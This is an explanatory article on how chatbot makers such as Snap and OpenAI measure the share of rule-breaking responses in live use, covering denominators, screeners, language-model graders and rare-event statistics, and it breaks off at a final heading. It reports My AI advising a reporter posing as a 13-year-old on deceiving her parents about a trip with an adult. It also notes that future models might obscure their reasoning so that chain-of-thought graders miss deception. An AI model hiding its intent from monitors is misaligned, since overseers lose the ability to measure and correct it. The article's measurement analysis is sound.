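# How chatbot companies measure rule-breaking responses in live use, and what a low rate shows

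## Snap's 0.01 per cent and the terms needed to read it

Query review is the examination of users' real messages to a chatbot, and the chatbot's responses, after the product's release. Before release, a company's staff test the system with prompts they choose themselves, whereas query review covers whatever users typed, in the proportions they typed it. Companies use it to find and fix faults. Some also publish a figure from it, usually the share of responses that broke the company's content rules, and parents, journalists and regulators then have to decide how much weight to give it.

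The best-known number of this kind came from Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat. In February 2023 Snap gave its paying subscribers My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT technology. Snap's *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements* (2023), published on 4 April, reported that only 0.01 per cent of My AI's responses, or one in 10,000, were "non-conforming". It said the launch had been six weeks earlier, but the UK data protection regulator's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) dated it to 27 February, 36 days earlier. The figure therefore covers at most about five weeks of use, by people keen enough on Snapchat to pay for it, before Snap opened My AI to everyone later in April.

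### What Snap counted

Snap defined non-conforming language as "any text that includes references to" violence, illicit drugs, bullying, hate speech, racism, misogyny, child sexual abuse, sexually explicit terms, derogatory or biased statements, or the marginalising of underrepresented groups. Snapchat's rules already prohibited all of these. According to Snap, the most common non-conforming responses included My AI repeating inappropriate words from a user's question.

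Taken literally, the definition is very wide. An answer about the Second World War refers to violence, and so does a plot summary of most crime series. In *Early Insights on My AI*, with data to June 2023, Snap counted over 1 million conversations about historical events, including the two world wars, out of 10 billion in total, so history alone already accounts for 0.01 per cent. The comparison is rough, because not all of those conversations touched on violence and the users by then were the general public. Still, a literal reading seems unlikely to have produced so low a rate in April. Whoever or whatever "deemed" a response non-conforming was probably applying a narrower standard that Snap did not publish.

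The definition is also too narrow, because it sorts text by subject regardless of who is asking. Nextgov's *'Alarming Content' from AI Chatbots Raises Child Safety Concerns, Senator Says* (2023) reports that a Washington Post reporter posing as a 13-year-old girl got suggestions from My AI for lying to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. Such advice can be polite and contain none of the listed language. The list also leaves out simple errors. Snap's later product page for My AI warns that responses may be "biased, incorrect, harmful or misleading", but an incorrect or misleading answer counts as non-conforming, and so towards the 0.01 per cent, only if it also touches on a listed subject.

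### Missing details

Snap did not state how many responses it had reviewed. One bad response in 10,000 and a hundred in a million both come to 0.01 per cent, but the second is much better evidence. Snap also did not explain how it had chosen the responses, or whether people or software had judged them. Arbisser and Calatrava (2023), two of the company's privacy engineers, noted in the abstract of their conference talk, *Building Generative AI Products Responsibly at Snap Inc*, that earlier research on harmful outcomes had concentrated on discriminative models (systems that sort inputs into classes), whose performance can be measured objectively. A chatbot writes free text, which in their view requires new methods. Snap published no error rate for the method it used in April.

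Snap also gave no breakdown by severity, so a repeated swear word and a set of instructions for buying drugs would count the same. In the same post, Snap wrote that it was "adding" OpenAI's moderation technology to its tools, which would allow it to assess how severe potentially harmful content was. The count was made before that addition, which may explain the missing breakdown.

Snap also gave no breakdown by age, which would have been useful because about 35.5 per cent of My AI's daily UK users between 1 March and 18 April 2023 were aged 13 to 17, according to figures Snap later gave the Information Commissioner's Office. By November 2023, when Snap described its data to the regulator in detail, it was recording an age band for each user, along with user and conversation identifiers for the queries. If it held the same records in April, it could have worked out a separate rate for teenagers.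 The regulator's decision also cites an internal Snap log of daily issues with My AI's responses from April to June 2023, so Snap was keeping a more detailed record than the single percentage.

Snap published the safety figure without a footnote, though it has disclosed this kind of detail elsewhere. When it published the popular topics of conversation in *Early Insights on My AI*, a piece aimed partly at advertisers, it added footnotes giving the dates of its sample and explaining that it had extrapolated from that sample to the total.

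Then there is the wording. Snap wrote that it had been running "reviews of the My AI queries and responses that contain 'non-conforming' language". On its face, that describes a review of text which something had already picked out as suspect. But a review of suspect text cannot by itself yield a share of all responses, and there are at least three ways to fill the gap:

- Snap drew a sample from all of My AI's responses, judged every one, and divided the failures by the size of the sample. The 0.01 per cent is then an estimate of how often My AI broke the rules.
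- Software searched the conversations for suspect text, reviewers confirmed some of what it found, and Snap divided the confirmed cases by all responses. Any failure that the software missed then counts as an acceptable response, and the true rate could be well above 0.01 per cent.
- Snap divided by the suspect exchanges alone, including those where only the user had written something inappropriate. My AI would then have failed once in 10,000 provocations, a far more impressive result, and one that Snap would surely have advertised as such.

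The second reading fits the text best. Elsewhere in the post Snap mentions "proactive detection tools" that scan conversations for potentially non-conforming text. A search for particular words would easily find the failure Snap reported as common, a chatbot repeating a rude word, but would tend to miss bad advice given politely. If Snap searched this way, its list of common failures partly reflects the search method. This is an inference, and the first reading remains possible. Business 2 Community overlooked the ambiguity and reported that Snap had analysed "all of the responses", which Snap had not claimed. With subscribers sending nearly 2 million messages a day by mid-April, a complete count would have required software anyway.

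### A log of ten conversations

A small example with invented numbers makes the terms for discussing such figures easier to understand. Suppose a chatbot has five users, who hold ten conversations with it in a day. A response is one message from the chatbot, and a conversation is a connected series of messages between the chatbot and one user. A word filter scans every response and flags any that contain a word on its list. A careful person then reads the whole log and decides which responses actually broke the rules.

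| Conversation | User | Subject | Responses | Flagged by the filter | Really non-conforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Film recommendations | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A | Fractions homework | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | B | Second World War homework | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | B | Football results | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | C | Names for a puppy | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | C | A quarrel with a classmate | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | D | Pasta recipe | 4 | 0 | 0 |
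| 8 | D | Plot of a crime series | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | E | Birthday party | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | E | Guitar chords | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5 users** | | **40** | **3** | **1** |

In conversation 6 the user types a slur about a classmate and the chatbot repeats it. That is the only failure of the day.

Prevalence is the share of all units in a period that have some property, here the property of breaking the rules. The denominator is the unit, and the total number of those units, by which one divides the count of failures. The log has three possible denominators, and the same slur gives a different prevalence with each:

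- by response, 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent;
- by conversation, 1 in 10, or 10 per cent;
- by user, 1 in 5, or 20 per cent.

All three are correct. A company that wanted to look good would publish the first, and a parent would probably care most about the third. Snap's figure is a rate by response, and nobody can convert it into a rate by user without knowing how the failures were spread across users. If each subscriber had received 100 responses, 0.01 per cent of responses could mean that as many as 1 per cent of subscribers had seen a failure. It could also mean far fewer, if a handful of people trying to trick the chatbot had received most of the failures.

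Companies sometimes confuse the units. Snap's *Early Insights on My AI* refers to 10 billion messages in its main text but 10 billion conversations in its footnotes. In the invented log, confusing responses with conversations would change a rate by a factor of four.

The other three terms describe how good the filter is. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that a classifier or reviewer catches. The filter flagged the only violation that day, so its sensitivity was 100 per cent, though a single case is next to no evidence. Specificity is the share of acceptable responses that the classifier or reviewer passes. The filter passed 37 of the 39 acceptable responses, or about 95 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations, which here is 1 in 3. The two false alarms were the answer about the war and the summary of the crime series. Read literally, Snap's definition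 would count both as failures because they refer to violence, and the rate by response would triple to 7.5 per cent even though the chatbot's responses were the same.

Suppose that in conversation 6 the chatbot had helped the user plan a cruel trick on the classmate without using any words on the filter's list. The filter would have flagged only the two harmless responses, and a reviewer checking its flags would have dismissed both. The company could then have truthfully reported that its review had confirmed no violations, even though the true prevalence would still have been 2.5 per cent.

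False alarms also matter much more when failures are rare. A filter with a specificity of 99.9 per cent wrongly flags one acceptable response in 1,000. Among 10,000 responses with a single real failure, it would raise about ten false alarms, so its precision would be 1 in 11 at best. If nobody checked the flags, the company would report a rate of about 0.11 per cent, eleven times Snap's figure. So either Snap's method had a specificity of about 99.99 per cent or better, or people removed the false alarms afterwards. Neither possibility reveals the method's sensitivity, and a method strict enough to raise almost no false alarms will often miss real failures.

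### A second figure, fifteen days later

On 19 April 2023, Snap announced in *SPS 2023* (2023) that it was releasing My AI to all users, and wrote that 99.5 per cent of the chatbot's responses conformed to Snap's community guidelines. The remaining 0.5 per cent, or one response in 200, is fifty times as high as 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,000.

Snap did not mention the earlier figure of 0.01 per cent in the new post. A Snap representative told Business Insider that the 99.5 per cent came from "our most recent analysis", the same phrase Snap had used for the 0.01 per cent on 4 April.

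A change in the standard Snap used is a more likely explanation for the gap between the two figures than My AI getting worse in a fortnight. Snap checked responses against a list of subjects for the first figure and against its community guidelines for the second. Snapchat prohibited everything on the list, so the guidelines must cover at least as much, and broader rules catch more responses. If that accounts for the whole gap, and the two analyses looked at similar traffic, then roughly 98 per cent of the responses that broke the guidelines fell outside the definition used for the first, better-known figure. A different sample or a stricter judge would explain the gap equally well, and Snap published nothing that would let an outsider tell which explanation is right.

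Both of Snap's percentages suggest that most exchanges with My AI were unobjectionable by the company's own standards, which is plausible because people mostly asked it about films, sport, games, pets and maths. Snap left out the facts about method that readers would need to judge whether the percentages support firmer conclusions, such as how My AI treated a 13-year-old or how it behaved when a conversation turned dangerous. In September 2025 a US senator was still asking the company for the "dates, scope, and results" of its chatbot evaluations concerning minors (Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Snap*).

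## How a company turns live conversations into a rate

Snap never explained how it arrived at 0.01 per cent, but the general method is older than chatbots. Social-media companies had long sampled what people saw on their services, labelled each item against their rules, and published the share that broke them. A chatbot company can do much the same with responses, though private responses are harder to label than public posts.

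### The measure for posts and videos

In 2019 Facebook, the company now called Meta, explained why it counted views of posts and not the posts themselves. A post harms people only if they see it, and some posts reach millions while others reach nobody. Facebook compared its measure to an air-quality station, which samples the air to estimate the concentration of a pollutant. Meta calls the measure prevalence and calculates it like this:

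prevalence = estimated views of violating content ÷ estimated views of all content

Meta's reviewers label a sample of views by hand. Sometimes two people label the same item, and if they disagree, a third decides. Meta then publishes a range, such as 0.18 to 0.20 per cent, to show the uncertainty from sampling. For the rarest violations, the sample contains too few cases for a range, so Meta gives only an upper limit.

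YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* introduced an equivalent rate for videos and put it at 0.16 to 0.18 per cent for the last quarter of 2020. Barnett (2021) reviewed the method in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, and Google paid for the review. A classifier scores videos for risk. YouTube then samples thousands of views a day, taking extra from the riskier groups, and trained people judge the videos. Barnett's example uses 4,000 views a day. At a rate of 0.18 per cent, a simple random sample of that size would contain about seven violating views, which is why YouTube concentrates on the riskier groups and combines the days into quarters.

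Barnett concluded that the sampling was sound. He also thought labelling errors were unlikely to be common, but he based this view on YouTube's procedures and had not evaluated the quality of the reviewers' decisions. Those procedures include audits, advice from senior colleagues and a two-week wait for corrections.

Changes in labelling can distort the rate. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the reported prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram went from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained its reviewers and organised their work, largely the same explanation it had given for several increases in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The two Instagram ranges do not overlap, so if Meta is right, the change in labelling moved the rate by more than the published uncertainty, which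 covers only sampling error.

These rates also change with a company's rules and with outside events. YouTube recorded a slight increase after it tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, and Google's *Transparency Report* says the rate will go up whenever the guidelines expand to a new type of content. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16 per cent of views in late 2025 to 0.20–0.21 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* attributes to "real world events".

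Snap now also publishes a rate of this kind. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) puts it at about 0.01 per cent of views of Snaps and Stories in the second half of 2025. This matches the 2023 figure for My AI, but it describes what users posted, so it is not evidence about what a chatbot wrote.

### A response with one reader

A chatbot's response usually has one reader, so weighting responses by views doesn't change the rate. Meta's measure treats harm as proportional to views, which would make all failures equally harmful if every response had one reader.

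Strangers who come across a vile public post can report it, but a chatbot's response has only one reader, who may well have asked for it. User reports are therefore a poor guide to what a chatbot gets wrong, and a company has to rely more on its own sampling.

Meta can lower its prevalence by removing a post before most people see it. Deleting a chatbot's response doesn't lower the rate in the same way, because the response reaches its whole audience at once unless a filter blocks it before it appears on the screen. The company has to decide whether to count blocked responses. Counting them gives a higher rate, which describes the model, while leaving them out gives a lower rate, which describes what users saw.

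The hardest change is that a response often can't be judged on its own. "Yes, twenty should be enough" is fine if the user is counting chairs for a party, but it may be a catastrophic failure if the user was asking about tablets five messages earlier. A reviewer can usually judge a video by watching it, but to judge a chatbot's response they have to read what came before, which takes time and intrudes on someone's privacy. Meta's measure offers little precedent because it leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct.

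### Which conversations are eligible

A company can sample only the conversations that it has kept and allows itself to use. OpenAI's researchers gave a detailed account of such a selection in 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, mainly wanted to forecast how a new model would behave, but to check their forecasts they had to measure failures in ChatGPT's live traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after leaving out a good deal:

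- Conversations of users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People with something sensitive to discuss have a reason to refuse, so this group may bring riskier subjects.
- Temporary Chats, a mode for conversations that users do not want in their history. The same reasoning applies, probably more strongly.
- Conversations with file attachments, which the researchers' software could not process. Attachments may include photographs of injuries, medical letters or screenshots of a quarrel.
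- API traffic, which comes from other companies' products built on OpenAI's models. Those companies write their own instructions for the model, and their users may be unlike ChatGPT's.
- ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Most of this is presumably office work and programming, so leaving it out may raise the rate of disallowed content.
- Traffic from OpenAI's own employees. Some of them try to provoke failures as part of their job, and a rate for ordinary users is better without them.

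The reasons for expecting higher or lower risk are inferences, because nobody outside OpenAI can compare the excluded conversations with the rest. Williams and colleagues describe their rates as most representative of the conversations that remained after filtering. They also studied only the "Thinking" versions of the GPT-5 models, which reason at length before they answer.

Excluding ineligible conversations could change the rate substantially. Suppose a fifth of all conversations are ineligible and responses in them fail three times as often as in the others. The true rate across all conversations is then 1.4 times the reported one (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3). If responses in the ineligible fifth never fail, the true rate is 0.8 times the reported one. Sampling more eligible conversations would not shrink the gap in either case.

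### Drawing the sample and removing names

Williams and colleagues sample uniformly, so every eligible user message, taken with the conversation that led up to it, has the same chance of selection. Long conversations and heavy users therefore supply more of the sample, as they should when the rate is per response. In the invented log of ten conversations, the conversation about fractions homework, with six responses, is three times as likely to supply an item as the one about football results, with two. A company that took one response from each conversation would give long conversations too little weight, and its rate would be too low if failures are more common late in long conversations.

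Some companies sample risky material more heavily, as Pinterest does when it measures what its users view (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*). The companies then have to correct for this when they calculate the rate, or it comes out far too high.

The rate depends partly on which dates the company chooses. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues used conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026, beginning a week after the model's release. For earlier models, they found that weekly failure rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models. Shifts in what users asked may have caused this variation, but so may OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions during that time. A company could therefore mislead readers by reporting only its best fortnight, even if it counted the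 failures accurately.

Before anyone grades the conversations, the company should remove names, account details and other identifying information. OpenAI does this automatically. However, removing this information can hide some failures. If a chatbot gives out someone's home address and the software replaces it with a blank, the grader may miss the failure, which would lower the measured rate. Without account details, the company also can't tell whether fifty failures reached fifty people or one, unless it gives each user a random code. It can also keep each user's age band, which would still allow a separate rate for teenagers.

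### Screening

Having a careful grader read every conversation on a popular service would be expensive. A company can instead grade a random sample, as Williams and colleagues did, or run a screener over every conversation. A screener is a cheap first classifier that selects conversations for closer review.

When the screener misses a violation, nobody looks at that conversation again, so the company counts the response as acceptable and the rate falls. A false alarm mainly takes up reviewers' time, because the closer review can correct it. This is a good reason to set the screener to flag too much. OpenAI accepts this trade-off for conversations about mental health. It says in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the unsafe ones.

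False alarms do more harm when a company wants to know how often its chatbot fails people in danger. This conditional failure rate is the share of bad responses among those given in a risky situation, such as a user speaking of suicide. Suppose the chatbot gives 100 responses to suicidal users and ten are bad, a rate of 10 per cent. If the screener mistakes people discussing a sad film for suicidal users and adds 100 responses to them, all fine, the rate drops to 5 per cent unless someone removes them, although the chatbot treated suicidal users no better. False alarms about responses have the opposite effect on an overall rate, raising it if no one checks them.

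### From a written policy to a label

Next, the company has to decide whether a response broke the rules. The crudest method is to check it against a list of forbidden words, which is inexpensive and consistent. But like the filter in the invented log, this method produces false alarms, which raise the rate, and misses, which lower it.

Companies now often use a grader instead, a language model instructed to label a response or conversation according to a written policy. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking with a separate instruction for each of 20 categories. Some categories, such as hate, harassment and sexual content, resemble those on Snap's 2023 list. Others concern how the chatbot behaves towards the user. For example, "Emotional Reliance" covers encouraging a harmful dependency, and "Mental Health" covers reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. A list of words could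 not define these, because whether a warm sentence is harmful depends on the conversation.

Small choices in the definition can exclude entire classes of failure. Under "Fabricated Facts", a response fails if the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates that it is not. An honest mistake does not count, however dangerous to the user. The grader has to see the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent. The measured rate would then fall even if the models deceived people just as often.

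#### One response or the whole conversation

Each of OpenAI's graders labelled only the final response in the conversation it received. This works well for a slur or a recipe for a weapon, but less well for harm that builds up gradually. For example, a user might come to believe over sixty messages that his neighbours are spying on him, while the chatbot agrees a little more each time. Any one response, labelled by itself, might pass as sympathetic. A grader asked about the entire conversation would have a better chance of seeing what happened. Reporting a rate by conversation instead of by response would not help if the graders still labelled single responses.

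#### How strict to be

Every grader has a threshold, set either by a score above which a response fails or by the wording of the instruction. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) compared language models with a single non-expert reviewer on adult-content cases labelled by specialists at Pinterest, the image-sharing service. With an instruction meant to avoid false alarms, GPT-5 caught 10.3 percentage points fewer of the true violations than the reviewer did. With a more balanced instruction, it caught 13.5 points more than the reviewer, but its false-alarm rate was also 16.5 points higher. GPT-5 flagged 21 percentage points more of the items with the balanced instruction than with the first one.

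Pinterest had filled this set with violations and difficult cases, so a 21-point gap is unlikely on ordinary material. Pinterest also combines models in practice, and the items were not chat. The experiment still shows that a company could change its published rate considerably by rewording one instruction, with no change in what users see.

Seven of the eight model set-ups that Tian and colleagues tried caught more violations than the single reviewer, but also raised more false alarms. Where violations are rare, an unchecked grader like these will tend to report too high a rate. A grader that misses many violations and seldom raises an alarm will report too low a rate, which will make the chatbot look safer to an outsider.

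Pinterest replaced the majority vote of three people with a language model for its prevalence figures, cutting the cost more than thirtyfold. To detect a decline in quality, the company tests the model on newly labelled content and periodically reruns it on an old set of items. Meta also announced in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence. In those reports, nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent of views to 0.07–0.08 per cent, and Meta credited language models that it had deployed to close gaps in enforcement. Better enforcement may explain the whole fall, but a company that changes its product and how it measures prevalence at about the same time should say how much each change contributed.

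#### Length and language

A grader may catch a larger share of violations in some kinds of conversation than in others. Suppose that 70 per cent of violations occur in English, where the grader catches 90 per cent of them, and the rest occur in other languages, where it catches half. It then catches 78 per cent overall, so the company's rate is about a fifth too low, ignoring false alarms. If the chatbot fails equally often in all languages, the published figures will make it look safer in the languages where the grader misses more violations. The chatbot would also look safer in long conversations if the grader lost track of what the user had said at the beginning.

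For posts and videos, companies have at least described how they handle different languages. Meta samples and labels content in several languages and is confident that the result is representative of the world. YouTube encourages its reviewers to consult language experts. Williams and colleagues give one rate for each category and model, without splitting it by language or conversation length.

A company can easily confuse the chatbot's performance with the grader's. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest models remained over 95 per cent reliable in difficult long conversations. That figure describes the models' responses, and how far to trust it depends on a separate measurement of how well the graders judged long conversations. A useful disclosure would give the grader's sensitivity and specificity for short and long conversations, and for each major language, checked against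 labels from people who speak that language.

### Human review and the limits of agreement

People may label a set of examples in advance to test the grader, or they may check the responses it flags. If they check only flagged responses, they can remove false alarms but cannot find rule-breaking responses the grader missed, so their corrections can only lower the rate. To find those, they also have to read some of the responses the grader passed.

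Each stage can miss violations, which lowers the final count. Suppose a screener catches 80 per cent of violations, the grader recognises 90 per cent of those that reach it, and human reviewers confirm 90 per cent of the violations they receive. The final count would then include about 65 per cent of all violations (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9). With all false alarms removed, a true rate of 0.015 per cent would appear as about 0.01 per cent.

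This assumes that each response has a correct assessment, but experts do not always agree on what it is. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to assess more than 1,800 responses in serious mental health situations, and they agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71 to 77 per cent of cases. They would almost always agree about responses to routine requests, such as one for a recipe, but many of the worst failures occur in difficult conversations like the ones they assessed.

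OpenAI estimated that 0.05 per cent of messages to ChatGPT contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a sample of 200,000 exchanges, that would be 100. Suppose one clinician reads the chatbot's responses to those 100 and judges 20 of them bad. Counting only these, the rate is 20 in 200,000, or 0.01 per cent. Suppose a second clinician also reads them and agrees with the first on 75.

The second clinician's total could then be anything from 5 to 45, depending on how many of the 25 disputed responses that clinician counted as failures. The corresponding rates run from 0.0025 to 0.0225 per cent, a ninefold range for the same set of responses. If each clinician counted about half of the disputed responses as failures, the totals might be 20 and 21. The two rates would then be almost the same, even though the clinicians agreed on only eight failures.

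Raw agreement also flatters reviewers, because two people who pass most responses will often agree by chance. Tian and colleagues correct for this with a standard measure called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two clinicians each reject about a fifth of the responses, they would agree 68 per cent of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Agreement of 75 per cent would then give a kappa of about 0.22, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If they each rejected half, the same 75 per cent would give a kappa of 0.5. OpenAI published the agreement percentages but not the share of responses its clinicians rejected, so outsiders cannot calculate the kappa.

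A rate can still be useful. If one reviewing team applies the same policy in the same way every month, a large fall in its count probably reflects a real change. Having more reviewers judge each response reduces inconsistency, but it doesn't correct a misreading of the policy that they all share. Because the experts disagree, the decimals should not be taken literally. A reported rate of 0.0103 per cent for failures of this kind implies more precision than the company's experts can provide. OpenAI warns that, with events this rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the numbers it reports.

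### The final count

The last step is to divide the number of rule-breaking responses by the total number of responses, and the company can do this for each category or for all of them together. Williams and colleagues report each category separately, per 100,000 responses. One response can break several rules, so adding up the categories would count some responses more than once and overstate the total. Publishing only the total hides a rare and serious category behind common, trivial ones.

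Rounding can also hide an increase of almost half when a rate is published to one significant digit. In Snap's report on the second half of 2025, the headline rate is approximately 0.01 per cent of views, but the rates for individual policies add up to about 0.014 per cent. Snap may have rounded down, or some content may have broken more than one policy.

A rate can also be wrong because of a simple mistake. Before checking their forecasts for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their inputs in a public archive. They entered the rate at which GPT-5.2 had fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 responses, when the correct figure was 267.7. They found the error during the analysis and disclosed it, noting that it had favoured their method.

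## What a sample can establish about a rare failure

Even if a company samples its live traffic fairly and its reviewers label every response correctly, chance limits what the company can claim, because the sample may contain unusually few failures, or none. When the failure rate is near 0.01 per cent, overcoming this problem takes a far larger sample than most people would guess.

### A clean sample

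The simplest case is a sample in which reviewers find nothing wrong. If the chatbot breaks the rules in a share p of its responses, one response is acceptable with probability 1 − p. If the responses are independent of each other, n of them are all acceptable with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to ask how high p could be before a clean sample had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening:

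(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If reviewers read 1,000 responses and find no failures, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.3 per cent, which is thirty times Snap's first figure. To say with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01 per cent, the company needs 30,000 responses with no failures.

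A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.01 per cent would rarely pass this test, since 30,000 of its responses contain three failures on average. To have an 80 per cent chance of producing a clean sample, a chatbot can fail no more than about once in 134,000 responses. A sample with one failure must contain about 47,000 responses, instead of 30,000, to support the same conclusion, and a sample with two must contain about 63,000. The company has to fix the sample size in advance, because the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds if it keeps reading responses until the result looks good.

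The responses also have to be independent, and in live traffic they often aren't. Suppose the 30,000 responses come from 3,000 conversations of ten responses each, and that when a conversation goes wrong, all ten responses are bad. The reviewers have then made only 3,000 independent checks, and the bound is 0.1 per cent. Real failures cluster less than this, so the correct bound lies between the two. Taking one response at random from each of 30,000 conversations would mostly solve this, though the company would have to weight each result by the length of its conversation.

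A bound for all users doesn't apply to any particular group. If teenagers receive a third of the responses, a clean sample of 30,000 includes 10,000 responses to them, and the bound for teenagers is 0.03 per cent. To claim a bound of 0.01 per cent for teenagers, a company needs 30,000 clean responses to them.

### Estimating the rate

More often the reviewers find some failures, and the company wants to estimate the rate. When failures are rare and independent, the number in a sample typically varies by about its own square root. If a sample is expected to contain 100 failures, the typical deviation is 10, and about 95 per cent of such samples will contain between 80 and 120. To estimate a rate to within a fifth with 95 per cent confidence, a company therefore needs about 96 failures (1.96 ÷ 0.2, squared), which takes about 960,000 responses if the rate is 0.01 per cent.

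*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019), which describes how YouTube samples videos, gives nearly the same number. A sample needs to contain roughly 100 violating videos to keep the error within 20 per cent. For the YouTube policies that are broken less often, more than half of uniform samples contained no violations.

Each of the following samples would let a company report a rate of 0.01 per cent:

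| Responses reviewed | Failures found | 95 per cent range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0003 to 0.056 per cent |
| 30,000 | 3 | 0.002 to 0.029 per cent |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005 to 0.018 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.008 to 0.012 per cent |

In the first row, the top of the range is about 220 times the bottom. Snap's figure comes without a sample size, so it could belong to any of these rows. A reader who knew the two counts could quickly work out the range.

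The upper limits that Meta gives for its rarest violations also have 95 per cent confidence. Meta's example is a limit of 0.04 per cent for terrorist propaganda. A simple random sample of about 7,500 views with no violations would give that limit. A sample of 15,000 views with no violations would lower it to 0.02 per cent, even if nothing on Facebook had changed. Meta warns that these limits can move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change in prevalence.

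An upper limit is still a good way to report a low rate, because a company with a small sample has to publish a high limit. But each limit has up to a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so a company that publishes limits for 20 categories should expect up to one of them to be wrong.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Few companies would pay people to read 960,000 responses, so most of the labelling falls to software, which makes mistakes. How these affect the rate depends on the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Violations make up a share p of all responses, and the grader flags most of them. Acceptable responses make up the remaining 1 − p, and the grader wrongly flags a few of those. The share that it flags, called the apparent rate, is the sum of the two:

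apparent rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If the true rate of violations is 0.01 per cent and a grader has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99.9 per cent, the apparent rate is 0.109 per cent. The grader flags about 1,090 responses in every million, but only 90 of them are violations, so its precision is about 8 per cent.

The apparent rate also changes little when the chatbot gets better or worse. With no failures, this grader would still flag 0.1 per cent of responses. If the failure rate doubled to 0.02 per cent, the apparent rate would rise from 0.109 to 0.118 per cent, which a company could easily dismiss as noise.

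#### Correcting for the mistakes

If the company knows how often its grader errs, it can solve the equation for p:

p = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and statisticians call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator. With the numbers above, it gives (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.01 per cent, the true rate.

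But suppose the company believes the specificity is 99.95 per cent when it is really 99.9. The corrected rate is then about 0.066 per cent, more than six times the true rate. If the company believes the specificity is 99.89 per cent, the corrected rate falls below zero. A mistake about sensitivity changes the result much less here. Assuming 80 per cent instead of 90 gives a corrected rate of 0.011 per cent.

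Measuring specificity this precisely takes a very large number of hand-labelled responses. Suppose people label 10,000 responses as acceptable and the grader has flagged ten of them. The estimated false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent, a specificity of 99.9 per cent, but the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. The corrected rate of rule-breaking could then be anything from zero to nearly 0.07 per cent.

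To estimate the corrected rate to within a fifth, the company would need about 12 million hand-labelled acceptable responses. A simple random sample read by hand would need only 960,000 responses, so the company would do better without this grader, at least for this purpose.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction for language-model graders, with a range that reflects uncertainty in both the sample and the grader's error rates. They mainly address tests in which a model gets a large share of the answers right. In one example, about 200 hand-labelled answers are enough for a range ten percentage points wide. That range is narrow enough to tell a score of 30 per cent from one of 60, but its width is a thousand times the size of a 0.01 per cent rate.

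Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest size their validation sets mainly by the number of acceptable items they need, and instruct their language model above all to avoid false alarms. They normally publish the uncorrected rate internally and apply the correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. By that rule, a company reporting 0.01 per cent could skip the correction only if its grader wrongly flagged fewer than one acceptable response in 100,000. Under the rule of three, showing this would take 300,000 hand-labelled acceptable responses with no false alarms.

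#### Using the grader only as a helper

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, does not require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The grader labels a very large sample, and people label a smaller random one. The company then subtracts the grader's average error in the smaller sample from the rate the grader found in the larger one. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples this gives more precise estimates than Rogan-Gladen. A tuned version lets the company give a poor grader less weight.

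Even so, when failures are rare, a language model grader can save a great deal of human labelling only if it almost never raises a false alarm. By the paper's formulas, with a grader that has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99.9 per cent, the tuned method would still need about 890,000 hand-labelled responses instead of 960,000, even if the grader could label an unlimited number. With a specificity of 99.999 per cent, it would need about 180,000.

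### A rate of 0.01 per cent that was almost all noise

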